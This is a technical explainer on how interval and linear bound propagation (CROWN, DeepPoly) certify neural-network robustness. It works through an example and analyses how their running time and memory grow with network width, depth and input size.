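# How the memory and time of linear bound propagation grow with network width and input dimension

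## What do interval and linear bound propagation compute?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) and linear bound propagation are two ways of proving limits on a neural network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. Given a photograph and a permitted amount of distortion, they compute lower and upper limits on each class score that hold for every permitted distortion. Both work through the network layer by layer. IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, while linear bound propagation, also called LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), keeps linear inequalities between neurons. On ordinarily trained networks, linear bound propagation usually gives limits much closer to the true range of outputs, but the time and memory it needs grow steeply with the size of the network.

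People want such proofs mainly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. Attack algorithms search for these changes, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that labeled a handwritten digit "eight". An attack with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts failed to change that label, but an exhaustive search found a change of the same size that made the network label the digit "two".

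Exact answers are available only for very small networks. Finding the smallest harmful distortion of a ReLU network's input is NP-complete. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. Bound propagation instead computes limits that always hold but may be wider than the true range, so when a proof fails, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

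### The network and the region

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b (convolutions are linear layers with a special pattern of weights). The ReLU then replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. For a network with m layers,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾  and  a⁽ᵏ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

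where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input x. The last layer has no ReLU, and z⁽ᵐ⁾ holds one score for each class.

The usual region is an ℓ∞ ball, the set of all images in which every pixel differs from the original image x₀ by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a common choice is ε = 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, which equals eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The region contains too many images to check one by one. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing just two values for each pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images.

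A margin is the score of the true class minus the score of one other class. If the lower bound on every margin is above zero, the true class has the highest score everywhere in the region, which proves that the label never changes there.

### Intervals

IBP starts from the interval [x₀ − ε, x₀ + ε] for each pixel. Suppose every input of a linear layer has an interval [l, u], with centre μ = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. The layer's outputs then have centres and radii

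μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. The new intervals run from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output interval is simply [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Since each linear layer takes two matrix products, the whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

For a single neuron in a linear layer, this rule is exact if the neuron's inputs can take every combination of values in their intervals, which they generally cannot after the first layer. If two neurons both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, a third neuron that subtracts one from the other is always zero. But IBP stores only the two intervals, so it must allow for the first neuron being 1 while the second is −1, and it returns [−2, 2]. The correlation between the neurons is lost even without a nonlinearity. Each later layer then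 starts from a box that already contains impossible combinations of values.

Linear bound propagation avoids this loss because it carries the expression x − x along and cancels it. For the same reason, it adds no error when a network is a composition of linear functions (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026, *Verified SHAP*), so all of its error comes from the nonlinear steps.

### Straight lines around the ReLU

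A ReLU interrupts the algebra, since max(0, z) is not a linear function of z. Sometimes the interruption is harmless. If a neuron's input z has a range [l, u] with l ≥ 0, the ReLU just passes z on; if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is stable and a single line describes it exactly. When l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the method encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two lines, its linear relaxation:

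αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some α between 0 and 1.

The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and is the lowest straight line that is an upper bound over the whole range. The lower line passes through the origin, and every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound.

Singh and colleagues choose between slopes 0 and 1 by which gives the smaller triangle between the two lines. The area is ½u(u − l) with slope 0 and ½(−l)(u − l) with slope 1, so a neuron whose range lies mostly above zero gets slope 1 and the others get slope 0. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule, except in how they break ties. Fast-Lin, an older method, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. Removing that restriction raised the average ℓ∞ distortion that Zhang and colleagues could certify on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%.

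The ReLU lies above both 0 and z, but the method keeps exactly one lower and one upper line per neuron to limit the number of bounds it has to track. If it kept both lower lines, a neuron that depends on p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ possible lower bounds, and the next layer would multiply that number again.

A small network from Singh and colleagues shows that linear bounds can be tighter than interval bounds. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and its first two neurons compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). Each of these lies between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic bounds their sum above by 4. Linear bound propagation instead bounds the neurons above by ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding these bounds cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ + 2, which is at most 3.

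### The backward pass

The standard order for these substitutions is backward mode, which starts at the quantity of interest and works towards the input. (Forward mode instead carries coefficients on the input towards the output.) Suppose we want a lower bound on a margin f. Subtracting the other class's row of the last weight matrix from the true class's row gives a row of coefficients A, so f is exactly A a⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ + d, where d combines the biases.

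The next step replaces each ReLU output by one of its two lines, and the sign of the coefficient settles which. If Aᵢ is positive, a smaller ReLU output makes f smaller, so a safe lower bound on f needs the lower line. If Aᵢ is negative, it needs the upper line. Writing sᵢ = uᵢ/(uᵢ − lᵢ) for the slope of the upper line, the new coefficient on the input of an unstable neuron is

Aᵢ′ = αᵢAᵢ when Aᵢ ≥ 0, and Aᵢ′ = sᵢAᵢ when Aᵢ < 0.

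Each negative coefficient also adds −Aᵢsᵢlᵢ to the constant d, because the upper line does not pass through the origin. For a stable neuron, the coefficient either stays the same or becomes zero, and the constant does not change.

The row A′ now refers to the values before the ReLU. Those values are linear functions of the previous layer, so multiplying the row by the weight matrix moves it back one layer. The new row is A′W⁽ᵏ⁾, and the method adds A′b⁽ᵏ⁾ to the constant. It repeats the ReLU and weight-matrix steps until the bound depends only on the input. An upper bound on f needs a second row, with the roles of the two lines exchanged. To bound several quantities at once, an implementation stacks their rows into a coefficient matrix, or A-matrix, with one row for each quantity and one column for each neuron in the current layer.

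What arrives at the input is an inequality f ≥ Ax + d that holds throughout the region. Concretization turns it into a number by taking the worst x. When every pixel can move by ε, the worst case moves each one against the sign of its coefficient, which lowers the value by ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a general ℓₚ ball the lower bound is

A x₀ + d − ε‖A‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

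The q-norm is the dual norm, and q is 1 for the ℓ∞ ball. The upper bound adds the last term instead of subtracting it.

Starting the backward pass from the margin, the difference between two output scores, can give a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. In the same small network, Singh and colleagues obtain the range [1, 5.5] for the first class's score and [0, 2] for the second's. These ranges alone allow a difference as low as −1. A backward pass from the difference itself gives [1, 4], which proves that the first class always has the higher score.

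The backward pass needs the lines, which depend on l and u, so every unstable neuron needs a numerical range before the pass reaches it. These ranges are called intermediate bounds. The first hidden layer's bounds are computed directly from the input region and are exact. Full CROWN then works through the later hidden layers in order, treating each layer's neurons as outputs and running a backward pass from them to the input, using the bounds already found for earlier layers. CROWN-IBP instead takes the intermediate bounds from IBP and runs a single backward pass from the output. This takes less computation but can reduce accuracy, since a wider range pushes the two lines further apart and may make a stable neuron look unstable.

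Zhang and colleagues developed the CROWN framework and also derived bounding lines for curved activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid. Singh and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure from program analysis, and their system, DeepPoly, also accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

Both began with rules for particular kinds of layer. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to general computational graphs and introduced auto_LiRPA, an open-source PyTorch library. Users write only the ordinary forward computation, and auto_LiRPA derives the bounds by traversing the graph, much as deep learning software derives gradients. The developers describe the library on its Ecosyste.ms page as the core of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the international verification competition VNN-COMP every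 year from 2021 to 2025.

### A worked example

A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, which Xu and colleagues use as an illustration, is small enough to follow in full. It has no biases. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the first hidden layer's values before the ReLU p₁ and p₂, and the second layer's q₁ and q₂. A raised plus sign marks a value after the ReLU, so p₁⁺ = max(0, p₁). The network computes

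p₁ = 2x₁ + x₂  and  p₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂,

q₁ = 4p₁⁺ − 2p₂⁺  and  q₂ = 2p₁⁺ + p₂⁺,

f = −2q₁⁺ + q₂⁺.

The original input is (0, 1) and ε is 2, so x₁ lies in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3].

We apply IBP first. The centres of p₁ and p₂ are 1 and 4, and their radii are 2(2 + 1) = 6 and 2(3 + 4) = 14, so p₁ lies in [−5, 7] and p₂ in [−10, 18]. The ReLU clips these intervals to [0, 7] and [0, 18]. The second layer then gives [−36, 28] for q₁ and [0, 32] for q₂. After the ReLU, q₁⁺ lies in [0, 28] and q₂⁺ in [0, 32], so the output lies in [−56, 32].

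A value of −56 requires q₁⁺ to be 28 while q₂⁺ is 0. This is impossible because q₁ reaches 28 only when p₁⁺ is 7, and then q₂ is at least 14.

Backward mode needs upper and lower lines for both neurons in the first hidden layer, since both are unstable. The upper line for p₁⁺ has slope 7/12, or about 0.583, and constant 2.917. The upper line for p₂⁺ has slope 18/28, or about 0.643, and constant 6.429. Xu and colleagues set the slope of the lower line to zero for every unstable neuron in this example.

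Next come the intermediate bounds for q₁ and q₂. A backward pass from these two neurons carries a matrix with two rows for the lower bounds and another with two rows for the upper bounds:

| Coefficients on | Bound | Row for q₁ | Constant | Row for q₂ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁⁺, p₂⁺ | lower | (4, −2) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| p₁⁺, p₂⁺ | upper | (4, −2) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| p₁, p₂ | lower | (0, −1.286) | −12.857 | (0, 0) | 0 |
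| p₁, p₂ | upper | (2.333, 0) | 11.667 | (1.167, 0.643) | 12.262 |
| x₁, x₂ | lower | (3.857, −5.143) | −12.857 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | upper | (4.667, 2.333) | 11.667 | (0.405, 3.738) | 12.262 |

Concretizing the last two lines gives [−36, 28] for q₁ and [0, 24.3] for q₂. The first neuron is unstable, and its upper line has slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and constant 15.75. The second is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

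Now the pass from the output can run. It carries one row for the lower bound and one for the upper bound:

| Coefficients on | Lower-bound row | Constant | Upper-bound row | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (1) | 0 | (1) | 0 |
| q₁⁺, q₂⁺ | (−2, 1) | 0 | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| q₁, q₂ | (−0.875, 1) | −31.5 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| p₁⁺, p₂⁺ | (−1.5, 2.75) | −31.5 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| p₁, p₂ | (−0.875, 0) | −35.875 | (1.167, 0.643) | 12.262 |
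| x₁, x₂ | (−1.75, −0.875) | −35.875 | (0.405, 3.738) | 12.262 |

In the third line of the table, the sign of the coefficient determines which line replaces q₁⁺. The coefficient is −2, so the lower bound uses the upper line, 0.4375q₁ + 15.75. This gives q₁ a coefficient of −2 × 0.4375 = −0.875 and adds −2 × 15.75 = −31.5 to the constant. The upper bound uses the lower line, which is zero, so q₁ drops out. The next line of the table recovers the correlation that IBP lost. In the lower bound, p₁⁺ influences the output through q₁ with weight −0.875 × 4 = −3.5 and through q₂ with weight +2. The matrix product adds these weights into a single coefficient, −1.5, whereas IBP takes the worst case for each path separately.

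At the original input, the lower linear function equals −0.875 − 35.875 = −36.75, and the upper one equals 16. Subtracting 2 × (1.75 + 0.875) from the lower value gives −42, and adding 2 × (0.405 + 3.738) to the upper value gives about 24.3. Backward mode therefore bounds the output within [−42, 24.3], compared with [−56, 32] from IBP. The true range of this network is about [−33, 18.9], with its minimum at the input (2, 1.5) and its maximum near (0.86, 3). The linear bounds remove about three fifths of the IBP interval's excess width over the true range.

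All of that gain came from the final pass. IBP had already given the range [−36, 28] for q₁, and the better upper limit for q₂ made no difference because that neuron is stable. CROWN-IBP would therefore have returned the same answer. In deeper networks the two schemes usually give different answers, because the interval errors accumulate from layer to layer.

The bound in the example also depends on the slopes of the lower lines. The area rule would give p₂⁺ a slope of 1 instead of 0, since 18 is larger than 10. If the ranges of q₁ and q₂ stay the same, this change moves the lower bound on the output from −42 to −66, which is worse than IBP's. The line with slope 1 falls to −10 at the bottom of the neuron's range, while the interval stops at 0 because a ReLU output cannot be negative. Xu and colleagues mention slope 0 as a choice that makes the relaxation provably tighter than the interval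 one. A later variant, α-CROWN, treats the slopes as parameters, called alpha, and optimizes them for the bound being computed.

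## How does running time grow with the width and depth of the network?

The worked example has two neurons per layer, so each of its backward passes carries only one or two rows per bound. With a thousand neurons per layer, the same procedure takes thousands of times as much arithmetic as running the network. We write c for the amount of arithmetic in one ordinary pass on one input. In a fully connected network, nearly all of this arithmetic is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. If the network has m layers of n neurons and an input of the same width, each layer takes n² multiplications and about as many additions, so c grows in proportion to mn². IBP takes about 2c.

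### One backward pass

A backward pass resembles backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. To find the gradient of a single number, backpropagation starts with one row of coefficients and moves it towards the input. It multiplies the row by the weight matrix at each linear layer, and at each ReLU it multiplies each entry by 1 if that neuron was active and by 0 if not. The bound computation differs only at unstable neurons, where the multiplier is the slope of one of the neuron's two lines, and some of these lines also add to the constant. The ReLU step takes a few operations per entry, while the matrix product takes about 2n. One row of a linear bound therefore takes about as many operations as one gradient, which is again about c, because each weight enters one multiplication.

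Backpropagation carries one row because training needs the gradient of only one number, the loss. A bound computation carries one row for each quantity it bounds, so bounding K outputs takes O(Kc) time, meaning time proportional to Kc, ignoring constant factors. Bounding every output from both sides takes 2K rows. Proving that a ten-class classifier keeps its label requires a lower bound on each of nine margins, which takes about as long as nine ordinary passes. With 1,000 classes, the proof requires 999 rows. CROWN-IBP takes only the time for these rows plus 2c for its interval bounds.

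### Every hidden neuron becomes an output

Full CROWN also runs a backward pass from each hidden layer to get the intermediate bounds, and these passes take most of its running time. Each hidden neuron that needs bounds adds a row, so N such neurons take O(Nc) time in total, and N is usually far larger than K. Intermediate layers typically have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last layer, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) give as a main reason the procedure is slower than backpropagation in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*.

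Full CROWN repeats the whole descent for each layer, even though the previous layer already has linear bounds in terms of the input. Substituting those stored bounds is valid but usually gives a looser result, because the sign that decides between a neuron's two lines depends on the sum over every path from the neuron to the quantity being bounded. In the worked example, stored bounds for q₁ and q₂ would have relaxed the two paths from p₁⁺ separately.

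### Counting the matrix products

For a network with m layers of n neurons, the count is short. The pass from layer k starts with that layer's weight matrix, which has n rows and n columns, and multiplies it by the k − 1 weight matrices below it. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Over all layers the number of matrix products is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2,

so the total grows as O(m²n³), compared with O(mn²) for IBP. The formula O(Nc) gives the same answer, because N is mn and c is proportional to mn².

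Zhang and colleagues stated this result when they introduced CROWN. They compare the time to form the last layer's coefficients to that of forward propagation. This can mislead, because their figure for forming the coefficients, O(mn³), is the time to run n inputs through the network rather than one. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) explains the formula by two nested loops over the layers, with a product of n × n matrices inside.

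Other papers write the running time differently. Müller and colleagues give O(n²N³) for DeepPoly, which is the same formula with n as the number of layers and N as the number of neurons in a layer. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, give only O(m²) because they count how many times the procedure steps from one layer to the next and treat the time per step as fixed. This is correct for networks that grow deeper at a constant width, but it omits the factor n³, which matters more when the layers grow wider.

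### Five layers of 1,000 neurons

A network with m = 5 layers, n = 1,000 neurons per layer, and 1,000 inputs has 5 × 1,000² = 5 million weights. A forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 10⁷ operations if each counts as one. Full CROWN needs 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 matrix products. Each has 10⁹ multiplications and about as many additions, so one side of the bounds takes 2 × 10¹⁰ operations. The lower and upper bounds need separate coefficient matrices, so the total is 4 × 10¹⁰.

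Bound propagation here takes 4,000 times as many operations as a forward pass, and in general (m − 1)n times as many. Multiplying c by the 5,000 neurons and by two gives 10¹¹ operations, which is more than the exact count because a pass from a hidden layer uses only the matrices below it, on average two of the five in this network.

Doubling the width multiplies the cost of full CROWN by eight and that of a forward pass by four. Depth has a weaker effect, as the same count shows for other sizes:

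| Layers m | Width n | Forward pass | IBP | Full CROWN | Full CROWN ÷ forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4,000 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 4 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 9,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.44 × 10¹² | 18,000 |

For a fixed number of neurons, bounding a deep and narrow network therefore takes fewer operations than bounding a shallow and wide one. Ten layers of 500 neurons have as many neurons as five layers of 1,000 but need only 2.25 × 10¹⁰ operations.

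Real classifiers differ from this model in their output and input sizes. They usually have few outputs, so the pass from the last layer takes almost no time. With ten outputs, the five-layer network needs six full matrix products instead of ten, and the ratio falls to about 3,000. But the input may be wider than the hidden layers. Every pass from the second layer onwards ends by multiplying by the first weight matrix, whose size depends on the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and on a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, these final multiplications account for half of the work.

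### Measured times on a CPU

Zhang and colleagues timed CROWN and Fast-Lin on one thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Skylake processor. The table gives their average times per image for ℓ∞ distortions with randomly chosen target classes. It also gives the predicted number of operations for one set of CROWN bounds, based on the count above. In their notation, m includes the output layer, so the four-layer network has three hidden layers.

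| Network | Predicted operations (billions) | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 3.3 | 0.78 s | 1.37 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 10.9 | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 107 | 8.98 s | 16.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 258 | 19.6 s | 36.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 412 | 28.1 s | 49.3 s |

Each running time covers a binary search for the largest ε that the method can certify, so it includes several complete bound computations. The networks rank in the same order by running time as by operation count. For example, the six-layer network of width 2,048 takes about three times as long as the seven-layer network of width 1,024. But from the first row to the last, the time grows by a factor of only 36, compared with a predicted 125. Larger matrix products probably run more efficiently on the processor, and the number of search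 steps may differ between networks.

CROWN takes roughly twice as long as Fast-Lin, whose parallel lines let a single coefficient matrix serve both the lower and the upper bounds.

More recently, Zhong and colleagues ran CROWN on one core of an AMD EPYC 9575F processor, as the first stage of a system that proves a network's robustness without revealing its weights. CROWN took 0.44 seconds on the four-layer MNIST network, which has 2.9 million parameters. With a count of 10.9 billion operations, that is about 25 billion operations per second.

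These times are short compared with those of the methods that CROWN and Fast-Lin replaced. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Fast-Lin took 1.12 seconds on the three-layer MNIST network, while a method based on linear programming took 52.7 seconds and was infeasible beyond 4,000 neurons. The running time of exact solvers can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Cubic growth in the width is much slower than that, but wide layers still take a long time.

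### What a GPU hides

On a GPU, the gap in running time between full CROWN and IBP appears much smaller than the gap in operation counts. Lyu and colleagues timed both methods on a normally trained MNIST classifier with an NVIDIA GTX TITAN X. IBP took 0.006 seconds per image and CROWN took 0.25 seconds, about 40 times as long. For the five-layer network above, CROWN needs 2,000 times as many operations as IBP.

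Much of the difference comes from how fully each computation uses the GPU. Running one image through a layer multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the GPU fetches every weight from memory for a single multiplication, and most of its arithmetic units sit idle. A backward pass with n rows multiplies two dense matrices, an operation GPUs are built for. Each weight is used in n multiplications, and the rows are independent, so thousands of arithmetic units can work at the same time.

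Müller and colleagues built their verifier, GPUPoly, around this fact. On an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the older CPU version of DeepPoly had a median time of 8.3 seconds per image on a 14-core processor. GPUPoly took 9.06 milliseconds on an NVIDIA V100, which is about 900 times faster. Only part of that speedup comes from the hardware, because the CPU program stored its coefficients in a sparse format that works poorly with vector instructions, and GPUPoly also skips work for neurons it has already found to be stable.

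The advantage stops growing once the matrices are large enough to keep the whole GPU busy. From then on, each doubling of the width multiplies the running time by eight. A GPU that sustains 10¹³ operations per second would bound the five-layer network in 4 milliseconds, but it would need 4 seconds if the layers had 10,000 neurons and more than an hour if they had 100,000.

Processing many images at once also removes much of CROWN's apparent advantage. With a batch of inputs, the ordinary forward pass becomes a matrix-matrix product too, so forward passes and IBP can use the GPU as efficiently as CROWN does. Training uses batches, so the ratio of running times during training is closer to the ratio of operations.

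Guarding against rounding errors requires further computation. GPUPoly replaces each coefficient with a small interval that contains every result the rounding could produce. According to Müller and colleagues, this more than doubles the number of floating-point operations and means the standard matrix libraries can't be used.

Memory often becomes the limit before running time does, because the coefficient matrices grow along with the amount of computation. Müller and colleagues report that GPU implementations of bound propagation that use standard matrix multiplication fail at about 170,000 neurons.

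### Half an hour for one image

Image classifiers reach such sizes quickly because they use convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, which keeps c low, but the layers contain many neurons. A layer with 64 channels at the full CIFAR-10 resolution of 32 × 32 has 65,536 neurons. If its filters cover 3 × 3 positions in 64 input channels, each neuron uses 576 weights, and running the layer once takes about 38 million multiplications. Carrying 65,536 full rows back through the same layer takes 2.5 × 10¹² multiplications, or about 10¹³ operations for both bounds. At 25 billion operations per second, this step would take more than six minutes. The rows start out mostly zero, so a program that skips the zeros can do less work.

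Lyu and colleagues ran into this problem with DM-large, a convolutional network that earlier work on IBP training had used for CIFAR-10. CROWN needed more than the 12 GB of memory on their GPU. On an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v4 processor, it took about half an hour to verify one image, and they left CROWN out of their comparison on that network.

The half hour is a rough figure for one implementation, and better software can reduce it. The network was trained with IBP, which leaves most neurons permanently at zero, so many of the rows belonged to neurons that need no relaxation. Müller and colleagues measured a median of 309 seconds for the CPU version of DeepPoly on a different CIFAR-10 network, which had 230,000 neurons and was also trained for provable robustness.

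At half an hour per image, computing bounds for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take the processor about 208 days. Certified training must compute bounds for every training image many times. A single pass through the 50,000 training images would take almost three years, not counting the time to compute gradients.

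## How much memory do the coefficients take as layers and images grow?

Lyu and colleagues ran that half-hour test on a CPU because the GPU didn't have enough memory. Memory is a harder limit than time because a slow computation still finishes, while one that needs more memory than is available stops with an error unless the program divides the work or moves part of it elsewhere.

### The largest pair of layers

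When a backward pass from layer k reaches layer v, its coefficient matrix has nₖ × nᵥ entries, where nₖ and nᵥ are the numbers of neurons in the two layers. At 4 bytes per 32-bit entry, the matrix takes 4nₖnᵥ bytes.

At the end of the pass, the program keeps only the numerical bounds and can delete the matrices before it starts on the next layer. Peak memory therefore depends on the largest single matrix, while running time depends on the total work on all of them. Lyu and colleagues give the memory as O(max nₖnᵥ), where the maximum is over all pairs of different layers and the input counts as layer 0. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples this estimate, but adding layers of the same width doesn't change it.

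The lower and upper bounds each need a matrix. Luna, a program described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), starts both as identity matrices with one row per neuron. The two matrices stay equal until the first ReLU with unstable neurons. Each image in a batch needs its own pair, since the lines that bound each ReLU depend on that image's intermediate bounds, so a batch of B images takes 8Bnₖnᵥ bytes. During a multiplication the program holds both the old and new matrices, which roughly doubles the total if neighbouring layers have similar widths. GPUPoly's protection against rounding errors doubles it again.

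In the network with five layers of 1,000 neurons, one coefficient matrix takes 4 MB, as much as one weight matrix. The lower and upper bounds each need a matrix, and computing the next pair requires room for two more, so one image takes 16 MB. The weights take 20 MB, and IBP needs 40 kB to store two numbers for every neuron. With 256 images, the coefficients grow to 4.1 GB, but the weights still take 20 MB because all the images share them.

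Batch size can determine whether a computation finishes. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran several DeepPoly programs on an NVIDIA A100 with 80 GB of memory. One of them, IVAN, finished analyzing a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 7,144 neurons in batches of 10 images, at 86 milliseconds per image. It failed with batches of 100 on two networks with the same architecture but different training. At the same speed per image, a batch of 100 would take about 9 seconds, well under the 1,000-second limit, so IVAN probably ran out of memory. On networks with more than 100,000 neurons, all the programs processed one image at a time.

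### Measurements on fully connected networks

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, estimate that CROWN needs room for (d + C)h² numbers on a network with d layers of width h. The first term counts the weight matrices, and C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. They also measured how much memory auto_LiRPA used on an NVIDIA A40:

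| Layers | Width | Before computing bounds | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 | 2.3 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 4 | 8,192 | 8.8 GB | 14.8 GB |
| 8 | 4,096 | 9.7 GB | 16.7 GB |

Doubling the width multiplied peak memory by 3.9, close to the predicted four. Doubling the depth multiplied it by 4.4, although under the formula it should grow by less than a factor of two if C stays the same. Much of this memory was in use before the bound computation began. The weights of the first network take less than 0.3 GB, but auto_LiRPA had allocated 2.3 GB by then. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to buffers that the library creates while it builds the computational graph. The layer-product rule covers only the coefficients, and a working library can need several times as much memory.

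### Convolutional layers

Between two fully connected layers, the coefficient matrix has the same size as the weight matrix, so if the network fits on a GPU, a few coefficient matrices for one image usually fit too. In a convolutional network, the coefficients may not fit even if the weights do, because a convolution uses the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

For one image, the coefficient matrix between two of the 65,536-neuron layers in the running-time example (64 channels at 32 × 32) has 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, entries and takes 17 GB. The matrices for the lower and upper bounds together take 34 GB, and a multiplication that produces another pair of the same size needs 69 GB. With 3 × 3 filters, the convolution between the two layers has only 36,864 weights, which take 147 kB.

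Storing only the nonzero coefficients takes far less memory at first. But each further convolution widens the patch of neurons with nonzero coefficients in each row, so this method saves less memory as the pass moves towards the input.

Memory grows with the number of rows as well as the number of columns. A pass from ten class scores back to a layer of 65,536 neurons needs a ten-row matrix of only 2.6 MB. CROWN-IBP computes only the rows for the class scores, while full CROWN needs the 17 GB matrix.

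### Larger images

In a fully connected network, the hidden layers can keep their widths when the image grows, and only the first weight matrix needs more columns. The coefficient matrices between hidden layers then stay the same size. Only the last coefficient matrix of each pass, which refers to the pixels, gets wider. Doubling the image's side length makes this matrix four times as large.

Doubling the side length of the image gives each layer of a convolutional network four times as many neurons, even though the filters keep the same number of weights. A coefficient matrix then has four times as many rows and four times as many columns, so it has sixteen times as many entries. The memory for ordinary activations grows only fourfold.

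The next table gives the size of one dense matrix, for one image and one side of the bounds. The convolutional layers have 64 channels at the full image resolution, and the images have three colour channels.

| Image | Neurons per convolutional layer | Between two convolutional layers | From a convolutional layer to the input | From 1,000 fully connected neurons to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
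| 32 × 32 | 65,536 | 17 GB | 0.8 GB | 12 MB |
| 64 × 64 | 262,144 | 275 GB | 13 GB | 49 MB |
| 128 × 128 | 1,048,576 | 4.4 TB | 206 GB | 197 MB |
| 224 × 224 | 3,211,264 | 41 TB | 1.9 TB | 602 MB |

The last row uses the usual image size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The input has 150,528 values, and a first layer with 64 channels has 3.2 million neurons. The layer's dense coefficient matrix on the input takes 1.9 TB, about 24 times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. A program can avoid building this matrix for the first layer by computing the bounds directly from the filters and the input intervals. A second layer of the same size needs a backward pass, which goes through the 41 TB matrix between the two layers and ends with a matrix of the same dimensions as the 1.9 TB one. VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, begins with two layers of this size.

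Most networks reduce the resolution of their feature maps as they go deeper, so the largest product usually comes from layers near the input. A deep layer with few neurons adds little to peak memory.

*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a program that represents each convolution as a full matrix, with one row per output neuron and one column per input neuron. This works well for 32 × 32 inputs, but the paper recommends applying the convolution directly for larger inputs because the matrix can use a lot of memory.

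### What training adds

A program that only verifies a network can delete each coefficient matrix once it has computed the next. Certified training can't do this so freely, because its loss includes the bound, and it requires the gradient of that loss with respect to every weight. A backward step multiplies a coefficient matrix A′ by a weight matrix W, and the gradient with respect to W depends on A′, so automatic differentiation software keeps A′ in memory until it has computed that gradient.

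As a result, memory depends on the sum of the matrix sizes instead of the maximum. Full CROWN on the five-layer network has 10 matrix products for each side of the bounds, so training keeps at least 20 matrices of 4 MB, or 80 MB per image, compared with 16 MB for verification. A batch of 256 images needs about 20 GB. Training memory also grows with depth, because the number of products grows with the square of the number of layers. With ten layers of the same width, there are 45 products per side, and the same batch needs 92 GB.

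These figures leave out the ReLU steps, which can require further copies. The slope of an upper line depends on the neuron's intermediate bounds, which depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the gradient also passes through the slopes. Computing that part of the gradient requires the coefficients from before each ReLU step. Optimizing the alpha parameters also requires gradients through the bound, even when the weights stay fixed, and the parameters themselves take up memory.

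A program can delete some matrices and recompute them when calculating the gradient, but this takes more time. Xu and colleagues had already ruled out full backward bounds for efficient training because of the number of neurons to bound. Bounding only the final outputs greatly reduces both the memory needed and the number of neurons to bound. With ten classes and 1,000 neurons per layer, each matrix stored during training takes 40 kB.

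### Limits reported in 2021

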